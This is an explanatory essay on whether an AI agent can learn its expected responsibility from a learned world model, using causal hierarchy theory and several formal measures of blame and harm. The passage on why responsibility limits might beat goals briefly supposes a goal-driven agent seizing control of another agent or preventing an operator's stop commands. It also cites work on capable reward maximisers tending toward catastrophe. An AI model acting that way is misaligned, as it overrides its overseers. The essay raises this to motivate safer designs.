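# Estimating expected responsibility from learned models: which counterfactuals can be identified

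## Causal models, three kinds of causal question, and expected responsibility

Expected responsibility is the degree to which an agent would be responsible for some outcome if it took a given action, averaged over everything the agent thinks might happen. The agent can calculate it before acting. Chockler and Halpern introduced the idea in 2004 in *Responsibility and Blame*, under the name "degree of blame", building on the theory of causal models that Judea Pearl and others had developed. It has since drawn interest in artificial intelligence because a program that chooses actions could use it to rule some of them out. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) set out to define responsibility in a form that an AI system could use while deciding, and thought it natural to demand that the system try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

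On many accounts, responsibility depends on what would have happened in the same case had the agent acted otherwise. No one can observe this, because the agent acts only one way in each case. Whether the agent can still learn its expected responsibility from what it does observe is a technical question, and stating it requires some terminology.

### Structural causal models

Suppose an AI agent has a job that it may pass to a second agent, which is already doing other work. At some point, a human operator will send the second agent a command to stop. The bad outcome is that the second agent misses this command. Let X=1 if the first agent passes on the job and X=0 if it does not, and let Y=1 if the second agent misses the command and Y=0 if it does not.

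A structural causal model is a set of equations that determine each modelled variable from its causes and background noise, together with a probability distribution over the noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as four parts, which are the background variables, the modelled variables, one function for each modelled variable, and the distribution over the background variables. Background noise, also called "exogenous variables", is whatever the model leaves out that still affects the outcome of a particular case. Once the noise has a definite value, the equations determine the value of every modelled variable.

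Suppose the handover has ten equally likely background conditions. In conditions 1 and 2, the network link is down when the operator sends the command, so the second agent misses it with or without an extra job. In condition 3, the command arrives on a channel that the second agent checks only when it has no extra job. In the other seven, the second agent receives the command either way. So Y=1 in conditions 1 and 2, and in condition 3 if X=1, and Y=0 otherwise.

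X has an equation too. For example, the agent might normally hand jobs over when its own queue is long. An intervention, written do(x), replaces that equation with a fixed value x and leaves the noise and the other equations unchanged. The value Y would then take in a particular case is a potential outcome, written Y_1 if the agent hands the job over and Y_0 if it does not. In condition 1, both are 1. In condition 3, Y_1=1 and Y_0=0, so Y is 1 only if the agent hands the job over.

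### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds, which he pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The first rung concerns observation, such as how often the second agent misses the command on days when the first agent happened to hand over a job. The second concerns intervention, such as how often the second agent would miss the command if the first agent handed over the job regardless of its usual reasons. The third concerns what would have happened in the same case under another action. For example, if the first agent handed over the job and the second agent missed the command, would the second agent have caught the command if the first agent had not handed over the job?

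The answers can differ widely, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented medical example. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks beneficial. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. The records are misleading because doctors mostly gave the drug to patients it helps.

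A rung-three question is what share of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken the drug. The answer is about 2%. No experiment could measure this share directly, because patients who have died untreated can't then be given the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the equations themselves. Anyone who has the full structural causal model can answer any question on any rung in the same way, by going through the background conditions one at a time and adding up probabilities, but an agent in the world usually doesn't start with such a model.

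### The number that experiments leave open

We generously assume that the handover agent has decided by coin flip whether to hand over in many past cases and has counted the results. It therefore knows that the second agent misses the stop command with probability 0.3 if it hands the job over and 0.2 if it does not. These are the rung-two quantities P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). They match the ten conditions above, of which three lead to a miss after a handover and two lead to a miss without one.

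Every case has both a Y_1 and a Y_0, although the agent only ever sees one of the two. Cases therefore fall into four groups:

| | Y_0=0 (no miss without handover) | Y_0=1 (miss without handover) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Y_1=1 (miss with handover)** | p | 0.3 − p | 0.3 |
| **Y_1=0 (no miss with handover)** | 0.8 − p | p − 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The experiment supplies the totals but leaves one number free, p = P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0). Once p has a value, the other three cells follow by subtraction. Here p is the chance that the second agent would miss the command if the agent handed over but would catch it, in the same case, if the agent did not. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The opposite corner, p − 0.1, is the chance that handing over *prevents* a miss. The difference between the two corners is the average effect of handing over,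 which is 0.1 whatever the value of p. This difference is all we can learn about the two corners from the coin flips.

The four inner cells make up the coupling of the potential outcomes, the joint distribution that gives how often each combination of outcomes occurs in the same case. In the model with the broken link, p is 0.1 because the handover matters only in condition 3.

Suppose instead that the second agent goes to sleep when it has too little to do. In conditions 1 and 2, the command arrives while it is asleep, and it would have caught the command if an extra job had kept it awake. In conditions 3, 4 and 5, the command arrives just when an extra job would have kept it too busy to notice, so it catches the command only without the job. In the other five, it catches the command either way. The agent still misses the command in three conditions out of ten with the handover and two out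 of ten without, but the handover now causes every miss that follows it, so p is 0.3.

A quantity is identifiable when every model consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. The chance of a miss after a handover is identifiable from the coin-flip experiment, but p is not, because both stories fit the experiment perfectly and p is three times as large in one as in the other.

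### From p to expected responsibility

The agent should care about p because, on the simplest measure of responsibility, p is its expected responsibility for a miss if it hands over the job. On this measure, an agent is fully responsible (degree 1) for a bad outcome that would not have occurred had it acted otherwise, and not responsible (degree 0) in every other case. Some finer measures allow fractional degrees, but this one is enough to set up the problem.

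The averaging needs a probability distribution, and this is where the agent's own uncertainty comes in. An agent's epistemic state is its probability distribution over causal models and background conditions before it acts. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) separates the two things an agent may be unsure of: how the world works, which is a matter of the equations, and what the true situation is, which is a matter of the background conditions. Write r(a, M, u) for the degree of responsibility that action a would carry in model M under conditions u. Then

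expected responsibility of a = Σ Pr(M, u) × r(a, M, u),

with the sum running over every pair of model and conditions that the agent considers possible.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but no marksman knows which is which. They fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Expected responsibility is easy to calculate here because everyone knows how rifles work and is uncertain only about which one has the live bullets. In their other example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills them, without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame. Chockler and Halpern add that what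 the doctor *should* have known may matter more, particularly in law. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) likewise uses probabilities from before the act. An agent deserves blame for an outcome only if, before acting, it thought there was some chance that its action would affect that outcome.

An agent with an epistemic state can always compute an expected responsibility, but it can learn that quantity only if data can correct its estimate. Suppose the handover agent gives probability one half to the broken-link model and one half to the sleep model. Its expected responsibility is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two models only when they give different probabilities to something the agent sees. If the agent sees only its own choice and whether the second agent caught the command,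 and if its usual reasons for handing over are unrelated to the ten conditions, the two models give the same probabilities to everything it sees. After a million trials the weights are still one half each, and the 0.2 still reflects only the agent's prior. An agent that could also read the network logs would soon be able to distinguish the two models.

### Why limit responsibility at all

A designer might prefer such a limit to a goal about the world because a goal about the world gives a capable agent reason to do almost anything that serves it. An agent told to make sure that the second agent never misses a stop command has reason to seize control of the second agent, or to keep the operator from sending commands at all. An agent that only limits its own responsibility for misses can stay within the limit by keeping the job. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives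 and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes will tend to bring about catastrophe, and they contrast such rewards with objectives that evaluate actions directly. A limit on expected responsibility evaluates the agent's own action, but by what the action would bring about, so their result does not carry over to it directly. The preference for limits over goals also appears in practice. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which covers 40 synthetic scenarios, recommends training agents to treat safety requirements as limits on the strategies open to them, and not as penalties to trade against reward. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short list of hard constraints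 that restrict what Claude itself does. They forbid Claude to assist a bioweapons attack but do not direct it to prevent one, and Claude can always obey all of them at once, because it can always refuse. A drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. For ordinary harms, which Claude is to weigh case by case, the company wants it to avoid being "morally responsible" for content or actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits, and lists the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions among the things to consider, which comes close to asking for an estimate of p.

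### The argument that an agent cannot learn it

Agents often learn a world model of their surroundings, which predicts what follows from a state and an action. The handover agent's world model might be a neural network that takes in the second agent's workload and the choice to hand over or not, and outputs the probability of a missed command. It would be trained on records of past cases, each with one action and one result. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, on rung two. In its example, a car can learn the answer to the rung-two question "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" by braking on some occasions and not on others. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a rung-three question, and no record of a single approach to a junction includes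 both braking and not braking.

Put together, these points make a short argument for a pessimistic conclusion:

1. Expected responsibility is a rung-three quantity. It depends on how often Y_1=1 and Y_0=0 hold in the same case.
2. Rung-one and rung-two data do not fix rung-three quantities. The broken link and the sleeping agent show this for p, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove a theorem by which almost every structural causal model has some rung-three quantities that the lower rungs leave open.
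3. A learned world model holds only rung-one and rung-two data, because its training records show one action and one result per case.

Therefore, an agent that relies on a learned world model cannot learn its expected responsibility, no matter how many cases it observes or experiments it runs.

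## Which measures of responsibility need counterfactuals

The argument's first premise, that expected responsibility is a rung-three quantity, is true of the simplest measure, under which the handover agent's expected responsibility is p. The premise doesn't hold for all the other measures researchers have proposed. The core of one measure requires only the two probabilities from the coin-flip experiment. Others require p, and some require more than p because they depend on how the outcome came about.

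### Comparing two probabilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base their degree of blameworthiness on how much more likely an action makes the outcome than an alternative would. For an action a, an alternative a' and the outcome Y=1, they calculate

δ = max(0, P(Y=1 | do(a)) − P(Y=1 | do(a'))).

δ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for handing over the job. It is 0 for keeping the job, because the difference is negative. The formula uses only the totals of the four-cell table, so this part of the measure is on rung two.

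The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that does not pull the lever has a δ of 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

δ is also a net figure. Suppose the second agent would sleep through the command in three background conditions and not two. Handing over would then cause a miss in three conditions out of ten and prevent one in three others. The chance of a miss would be 0.3 either way and δ would be 0, even though the handover would have caused every miss that followed it.

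The full measure has a second factor, for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ for Tom's death is 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by

(N − max(c(a') − c(a), 0)) / N,

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less cost matters.

The cost term can reintroduce rung-three counterfactuals. To calculate c(a), the modeller picks variables that describe the action's burden on the agent, such as danger or effort. In each possible case, the modeller sets these variables to the values they would have under a, leaves everything else as it actually is in that case, and records how much utility this loses. "Everything else" includes the effects of the agent's actual action, which may not be a. The calculation can therefore combine one variable's value under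 a with another's value under a different action, and no experiment shows the two together.

Often this causes no problem. If utility is the sum of one part for the cost variables and another for everything else, and the cost variables affect nothing else, then c(a') − c(a) is a difference between two averages, one for each action. But suppose that the handover agent would normally hand over in every case, and that its only cost is finishing a job late. Handing over never makes the job late, and keeping it does so half the time. A late job costs 1 unit of utility, plus another 2 if the operator is also dealing with a missed command. The cost of keeping the job is then 0.5 + 2q, where q is the chance both that the job would be late if the agent kept it and that the second agent would miss the command if the agent handed it over. Experiments are consistent with any q from 0 to 0.3, so with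 N=2, the degree of blameworthiness for handing over can be anything from 0.045 to 0.075. Without the extra 2 units, it is exactly 0.075.

Their definition of intention uses the same kind of mixture. It compares the agent's action with a world in which the agent acts differently but certain outcomes keep the values the original action would have given them.

### How close a case came to depending on the action

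Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that distinguishes a candidate's 11–0 victory from a 6–5 victory. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote was decisive. In the 11–0 election none was, although the votes together clearly produced the result. Their measure rests on a test for an actual cause, an event that brought about an outcome in one particular case. Given a model and its background conditions, X=x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

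1. X=x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and a choice of values for them, under which the outcome disappears if X changes but remains if X keeps its actual value. It must also remain if any of the variables outside W go back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X=x would pass the test. This keeps irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze at the moment of the act, from counting as part of the cause.

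The degree of responsibility is 0 if X=x is not an actual cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that have to differ from their actual values. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

Halpern later changed the second condition to require that the variables in W keep their actual values, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this version. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw is an actual cause because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy had still not thrown.

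Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. In the 6–5 election, the degrees of the six majority voters add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) includes a warning that the degree does not act like a probability, and gives another example in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. If all eleven votes go to the same candidate, the first voter's degree is 1 and the second's is 1/2, because the second becomes decisive once the first splits the eight votes evenly.

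The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the agent's epistemic state. Suppose one of the eleven voters plans to vote for Mr. B and thinks that each of the other ten will independently do so with probability 1/2. With probability 0.246, exactly five of them will, and this voter's degree of responsibility will be 1. With probability 0.205, six will, and it will be 1/2. Weighting each degree by its probability and adding the results for five through ten other votes gives a degree of blame for Mr. B's victory of about 0.40. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the same vote has a δ of 0.246, the chance that it will be decisive. The difference of about 0.15 comes from elections that Mr. B would have won without this vote.

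An expected value of 1/(k+1) is a rung-three quantity, because k depends on what would have happened in the same case under changes that no one made. The voter can calculate it only because majority rule provides the equation. The handover agent has no such equation. If its model contains only X and Y, W must be empty, so its degree of responsibility is 1 when the miss depends on the handover and 0 otherwise, and its degree of blame is p.

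With more variables, p may not be enough. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her, so on the simplest measure she has no responsibility. Chockler and Halpern give her a degree of 1/2 if the model records only who threw, and 1 if it also records whose rock hit. So her degree of responsibility depends on intermediate steps and on which of them the modeller includes.

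### The chance of causing the outcome

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use a different test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that all held and together guaranteed the outcome, and the set would not have guaranteed it without the action. For example, if three walkers lift a tree trunk off a jogger and any two could have lifted it, each of the three is a cause of the rescue.

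They then define an action's avoidance potential as the number of ways the other people involved might feasibly act in which the action would *not* be a cause of the outcome. An agent is responsible if its action was a cause and some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. The restriction to reasonable alternatives partly serves the same purpose as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost term. For example, a driver who gives up a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the robbery in which the hijacker uses it, because refusing was not a reasonable alternative.

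Beckers restates the comparison in probabilities, so that the agent fails the test if some alternative would have been less likely to cause the outcome. Each probability is on rung three. In the handover example, with only X and Y in the model, handing over causes a miss with probability p and keeping the job causes one with probability p − 0.1. The agent can therefore tell that keeping the job is less likely to cause a miss without knowing p.

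This result depends on defining a cause as something without which the outcome would not have happened. Beckers's bombing example shows what can go wrong under a different definition. A bomb has three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if only the first switch is on, the second works if only the second switch is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on. A different assassin controls each switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first assassin will turn on the first switch.

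| Second assassin's choice | First switch on (0.6) | First switch off (0.4) | Chance of explosion | Chance of causing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Second switch on** | Explosion, but his choice is not a cause | Explosion, and his choice is a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Second switch off** | Explosion, and his choice is a cause | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the surprising entry, the second assassin counts as a cause even though he leaves his switch off. With the first switch on and the second off, the first and third detonators both work. The first detonator is enough to explode the bomb, and it works only because the second switch is off. If the second assassin had turned his switch on, the third detonator would still have exploded the bomb.

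An assassin who wanted to minimise his chance of causing the explosion would therefore turn the switch on and guarantee the explosion. Beckers shows that this holds under NESS, the later Halpern–Pearl test and his own refinement of NESS, which also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same path. The problem arises because these definitions can count an action as a cause of an explosion that would have happened anyway. The simplest measure avoids it, because turning the switch on makes the difference with probability 0.4 and leaving it off never does.

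Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should come first and the probability of causing it second. On his definition, an agent that does a is responsible for an outcome if a caused it and there was an alternative a' for which one of two things holds:

1. The agent thought that a made the outcome more likely than a' would.
2. The agent thought that both made it equally likely, but that a was more likely to cause it.

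The first clause is on rung two and the second on rung three. The second covers cases like a firing squad in which every rifle is loaded and no one misses. If each shooter is certain that the others will shoot, none of them makes the death more likely, so under the first clause alone no one would be responsible. But an agent that estimates probabilities from data will rarely find an exact tie, so the first clause will usually decide the comparison, as it does for the handover, where 0.3 is more than 0.2.

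Rung-three counterfactuals are needed again when a measure requires that the action actually caused the outcome. Beckers's *degree* of responsibility is 0 if it did not. If it did, the degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that the designer chooses. In the handover example both increases are 0.1, so the degree is 0.1(1 + α) whenever the handover causes a miss. Its expected value before acting is p × 0.1(1 + α), which the coin flips do not determine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also treat blameworthiness as only one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside actual causation and intention. An agent that uses their δ alone limits its expected blame but does not estimate its moral responsibility in their full sense.

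### Harm and benefit

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment. If U_a is the person's utility under action a and U_d is their utility in the same case under the default, then

expected harm = E[max(0, U_d − U_a)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U_a − U_d)].

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, who live or die as they would have without it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the patients divide up like this:

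| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive only if treated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Survive only if untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Survive either way | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Die either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Survive with treatment** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

A trial comparing each treatment with no treatment would find the same survival rates for both, 0.8 with treatment and 0.5 without. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 does so in one case out of ten. Richens and colleagues can calculate this harm because their example specifies how each treatment works.

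They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. This follows because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any number z. For both treatments, the net benefit is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the handover example, suppose a caught command is worth 1, a missed command is worth 0 and the default is to keep the job. The expected harm of handing over is then p and the expected benefit is p − 0.1. The net is −0.1 whatever the value of p, so of these three quantities only the net is on rung two.

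### Which averages depend on p

Richens and colleagues' harm and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ combine almost the same quantities in a different order. δ averages first and then takes the maximum, so it requires only one average for each action. Harm takes the maximum within each case before averaging, so it depends on which outcomes the different actions would produce in the same case.

The four cells of the handover table make this precise. Suppose a measure assigns a score to handing over in each type of case. Its expected value is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the probability of its cell:

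| Rule for scoring a handover | Miss only with handover (p) | Miss either way (0.3 − p) | Miss only without handover (p − 0.1) | No miss either way (0.8 − p) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible if the handover made the difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Also half responsible if the miss would have happened anyway | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 + p/2 |
| Responsible for any miss after a handover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
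| Harm minus benefit | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |

p drops out exactly when the scores for the two cells in which the handover matters add up to the same total as the scores for the two cells in which it doesn't. This is the same as saying that the score is a sum of one term that depends only on Y_1 and another that depends only on Y_0. A difference passes this test. The event that one thing caused another does not, and neither does a maximum taken in each case, unless the action can only ever push the outcome in one direction.

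Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove the rule for any finite number of actions and outcomes. They assume that the data include every action and that, among cases with the same observed features, the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Under these assumptions, the expected score of every policy is identifiable if and only if the score is a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome. If the aim is only to compare policies, the score may also include any term that is the same whatever the agent does.

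Their result also shows that a measure can refer to what would have happened without requiring rung-three information. Consider a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. No one can observe how this detained person would have behaved, but the average regret requires only the share of arrestees who commit no crime when released, which the judge can learn from others. If the judge also wants to count cases in which a released person commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, the score depends jointly on two potential outcomes of the same person, so its average is not identifiable. The handover agent can learn how often it would be needlessly cautious, as the judge can with detention. In 70% of the cases in which it keeps the job, it could have handed the job over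 without a miss.

So premise 1 is too broad. It holds for any measure whose score combines the two potential outcomes in a way that doesn't split into separate terms, but not for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, harm minus benefit, or a strict rule that holds an agent responsible for every miss after a handover.

### Why people prefer one kind or the other

One reason to want more than δ is that it can assign no responsibility when several agents each make the outcome certain. Beckers raises this objection with a firing squad, and Braham and van Hees raise a similar one with two snipers who shoot a victim at once. Each sniper could have avoided being a cause of the death, even though neither could have saved the victim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that if every fisherman has good reason to think the others will overfish, each may get much less than an equal share of the blame for the collapse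 of the fish stock. They suggest using Chockler and Halpern's measure to divide the blame in such cases.

Richens and colleagues have a different reason, which is that people care whether a doctor or a disease caused a death. They prove that no objective can capture this in every situation if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually follows. Adding a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, for example, would not always work. For any such objective, the way in which actions lead to outcomes can change so that the best policy by that objective is needlessly harmful, provided that the user cares enough about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would be at least as good for the user on average and do less harm. An objective that subtracts a penalty for expected harm avoids this, even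 after such a change.

The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. The alternative also requires a correct causal model of the new environment, including the coupling. So does their case study of the drug aripiprazole, in which a slightly lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. They fitted the dose–response model to trial data, but the calculation of harm also assumes that the same random parameters and noise apply to a given case at every dose. The trials did not test that assumption, because no one received two doses at once.

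On the other side, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) defends measures based only on what experiments can show. Its most practical objection is that, when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die. In the two-treatment example, suppose treatment 2 improves so that it cures 82% and kills 18%, with an expected harm of 0.09. An agent that subtracts expected harm from the survival rate scores treatment 2 at 0.73 and treatment 1 at 0.80. It therefore picks treatment 1, and two more patients in every hundred die. The article also quotes the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Mueller and Pearl defend that approach. In a later exchange with them, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) argues that both camps would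 make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

A further objection is that counterfactual preferences are incoherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. The player gets 1 unit of utility for choosing the first gun and surviving when the second would have killed them, but only half a unit for choosing the second and surviving when the first would have killed them. If the guns are independent, the first choice has expected utility 5/42 and the second 3/42, so under these preferences the player should take the more dangerous gun.

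Koch and colleagues reply that the utilities are odd, not the framework. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, where bail slightly lowers the overall rate of rearrest but causes some people to be rearrested who otherwise would not have been. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the rearrests that bail causes than to those it prevents. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if the agent ranks outcomes together with those that would have followed from other actions, but this result does not identify the coupling between the outcomes of different actions.

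## What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that observations and experiments do not fix rung-three quantities. The broken link and the sleeping agent show this for p in one example. The causal hierarchy theorem, by Bareinboim and colleagues, proves that experiments leave some rung-three statement open in almost every structural causal model. This is weaker than the premise sounds, because the open statement may not be the one that an agent needs.

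### Agreement and collapse

The theorem sorts statements about a model by the highest-rung probability they mention. P(Y=1) is on rung one, P(Y_1=1) is on rung two, and P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0) is on rung three. Two models agree on a rung if the same statements on that rung are true in both.

Rung three *collapses* to rung two in a model M if every model that agrees with M on rung two also agrees with it on rung three. If this happened in a model that described the real world, someone who knew the result of every possible experiment could answer any counterfactual question. They could use any model that fitted all the results to calculate the answer, even if its equations were not the true ones.

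The theorem covers models with finitely many modelled variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The rivals to M must have the same modelled variables, but their equations and background noise can be anything. Writing M ~₂ N for agreement on rung two and M ~₃ N for agreement on rung three, we can put the definition and the theorem like this:

- Rung three collapses to rung two in M if, for every N, M ~₂ N implies M ~₃ N.
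- The models in which any rung collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

Lebesgue measure is ordinary length, area or volume, extended to any number of dimensions. To apply it, Bareinboim and colleagues treat all the models that agree on rung three as a single point, whose coordinates are probabilities. The handover table is a small example. Its four cells can't be negative and add up to 1, so every possible table is a point in a tetrahedron with one corner for each cell. The coin flips determine p only if one of the two actions makes a miss certain or impossible, and such tables lie along four of the tetrahedron's six edges. Edges have no volume, so a table drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the tetrahedron has zero probability of landing on one, though it is possible.

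For every model, there is another that agrees with it on all observations (rung one) but differs on at least one experiment (rung two).

### Moving a little probability

To prove that rung three almost never collapses to rung two, Bareinboim and colleagues had to change a model without changing the result of any experiment. Adding or removing a cause usually changes some result, so they changed the noise. They took two background conditions in which some potential outcome has different values, and swapped those values with a small probability.

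In the broken-link model, the second agent misses the command in condition 1 and catches it in condition 4, whatever the first agent does. We can move a small probability ε from each of these conditions to two new ones. In one, the second agent misses the command only if there is a handover, and in the other, only if there isn't.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss either way | 0.2 | 0.2 − ε |
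| Miss only with handover (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 + ε |
| Miss only without handover | 0 | ε |
| No miss either way | 0.7 | 0.7 − ε |
| **Chance of a miss with handover** | **0.3** | **0.3** |
| **Chance of a miss without handover** | **0.2** | **0.2** |

The coin flips come out the same, but p has gone up by ε. Each of the ten conditions has probability 0.1, so ε can be as large as 0.1. The same swap with conditions 2 and 5 can add another 0.1. Making both swaps in full brings p to 0.3 and gives the coupling of the sleeping agent.

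With more variables, the swap must also preserve the results of every experiment on the others. Bareinboim and colleagues check this for the drug example, in which high blood pressure affects survival only by changing what doctors prescribe. In one background condition, a resistant patient survives only with high blood pressure, and in another only without it. They lower the probability of each condition by 0.005 and add two new conditions with probability 0.005 each, one in which the patient survives either way and one in which the patient dies either way. The distributions of all observational and experimental results stay the same, but the chance that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure rises by 0.005.

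### Two models that no experiment can separate

The disagreement can be much larger than 0.005. In another of their examples, X=1 if a patient receives a treatment and Y=1 if the patient survives. The background noise comes from two fair coins, U1 and U2. In both models X=U1, so the first coin determines who gets the treatment.

In the *inert* model, Y=U2 and the treatment does nothing. In the *mixed* model, Y=U2 for treated patients and Y=1−U2 for untreated ones, so the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Each row of the table has probability 1/4:

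| U1 | U2 | X | Inert: Y | Inert: Y_0 | Inert: Y_1 | Mixed: Y | Mixed: Y_0 | Mixed: Y_1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs in a quarter of cases. Half survive whether everyone gets the treatment or no one does. Fixing Y doesn't distinguish the models either, because X still takes each value half the time. The models therefore predict the same results for every observation and every experiment.

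Suppose that a patient received the treatment and died. Only the third row fits. In that row, Y_0 is 0 in the inert model, so the patient would have died anyway, but it is 1 in the mixed model, so the patient would have lived without the treatment. The probability that the treatment made the difference is therefore 0 in the inert model and 1 in the mixed model.

On the simplest measure, a doctor who treats a patient has an expected responsibility for the patient's death of P(Y_1=0, Y_0=1), which is 0 in the inert model and 1/2 in the mixed one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, however, is 0 in both.

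A third model in the same example shows that observational records don't always determine the result of an experiment. Patients get the treatment when the two coins match. They survive if the first coin is 1, whether or not they are treated. If the first coin is 0 and the second is 1, they would survive only if treated, but without intervention they never are, because the coins don't match. The records therefore look just like those of the other two models. But if everyone got the treatment, 3/4 of patients would survive, not 1/2.

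### How much information is missing

A system with many variables can have many such gaps. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures them in bits, by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the missing answers from the results of every experiment. Here, an experiment sets any number of variables to fixed values.

His simpler construction repeats the treatment example, say, 100 times, with a separate treatment and outcome each time. Each pair can follow either the inert model or the mixed one, so there are 2^100 possible systems, and every experiment has the same result in all of them. Specifying the counterfactual answers for one system generally takes about 100 bits beyond the experimental results.

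In a second construction, each outcome can depend on any set of the treatments. Changing one treatment in the set flips the outcome, but each outcome also depends on its own fair coin flip, so experiments can't detect the effect. With 100 treatments and 100 outcomes, experiments can't provide about 10,000 bits of information about which treatments affect which outcomes. In general, the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables. More experiments don't reduce it, because the distribution of their results is known in advance.

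Emadi proves that nearly all systems in these two families have gaps of this size. He designed the families to have large gaps, though, so we can't infer from the result how large the gap is in an ordinary system. In the handover example, the coin flips leave only one number undetermined.

### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

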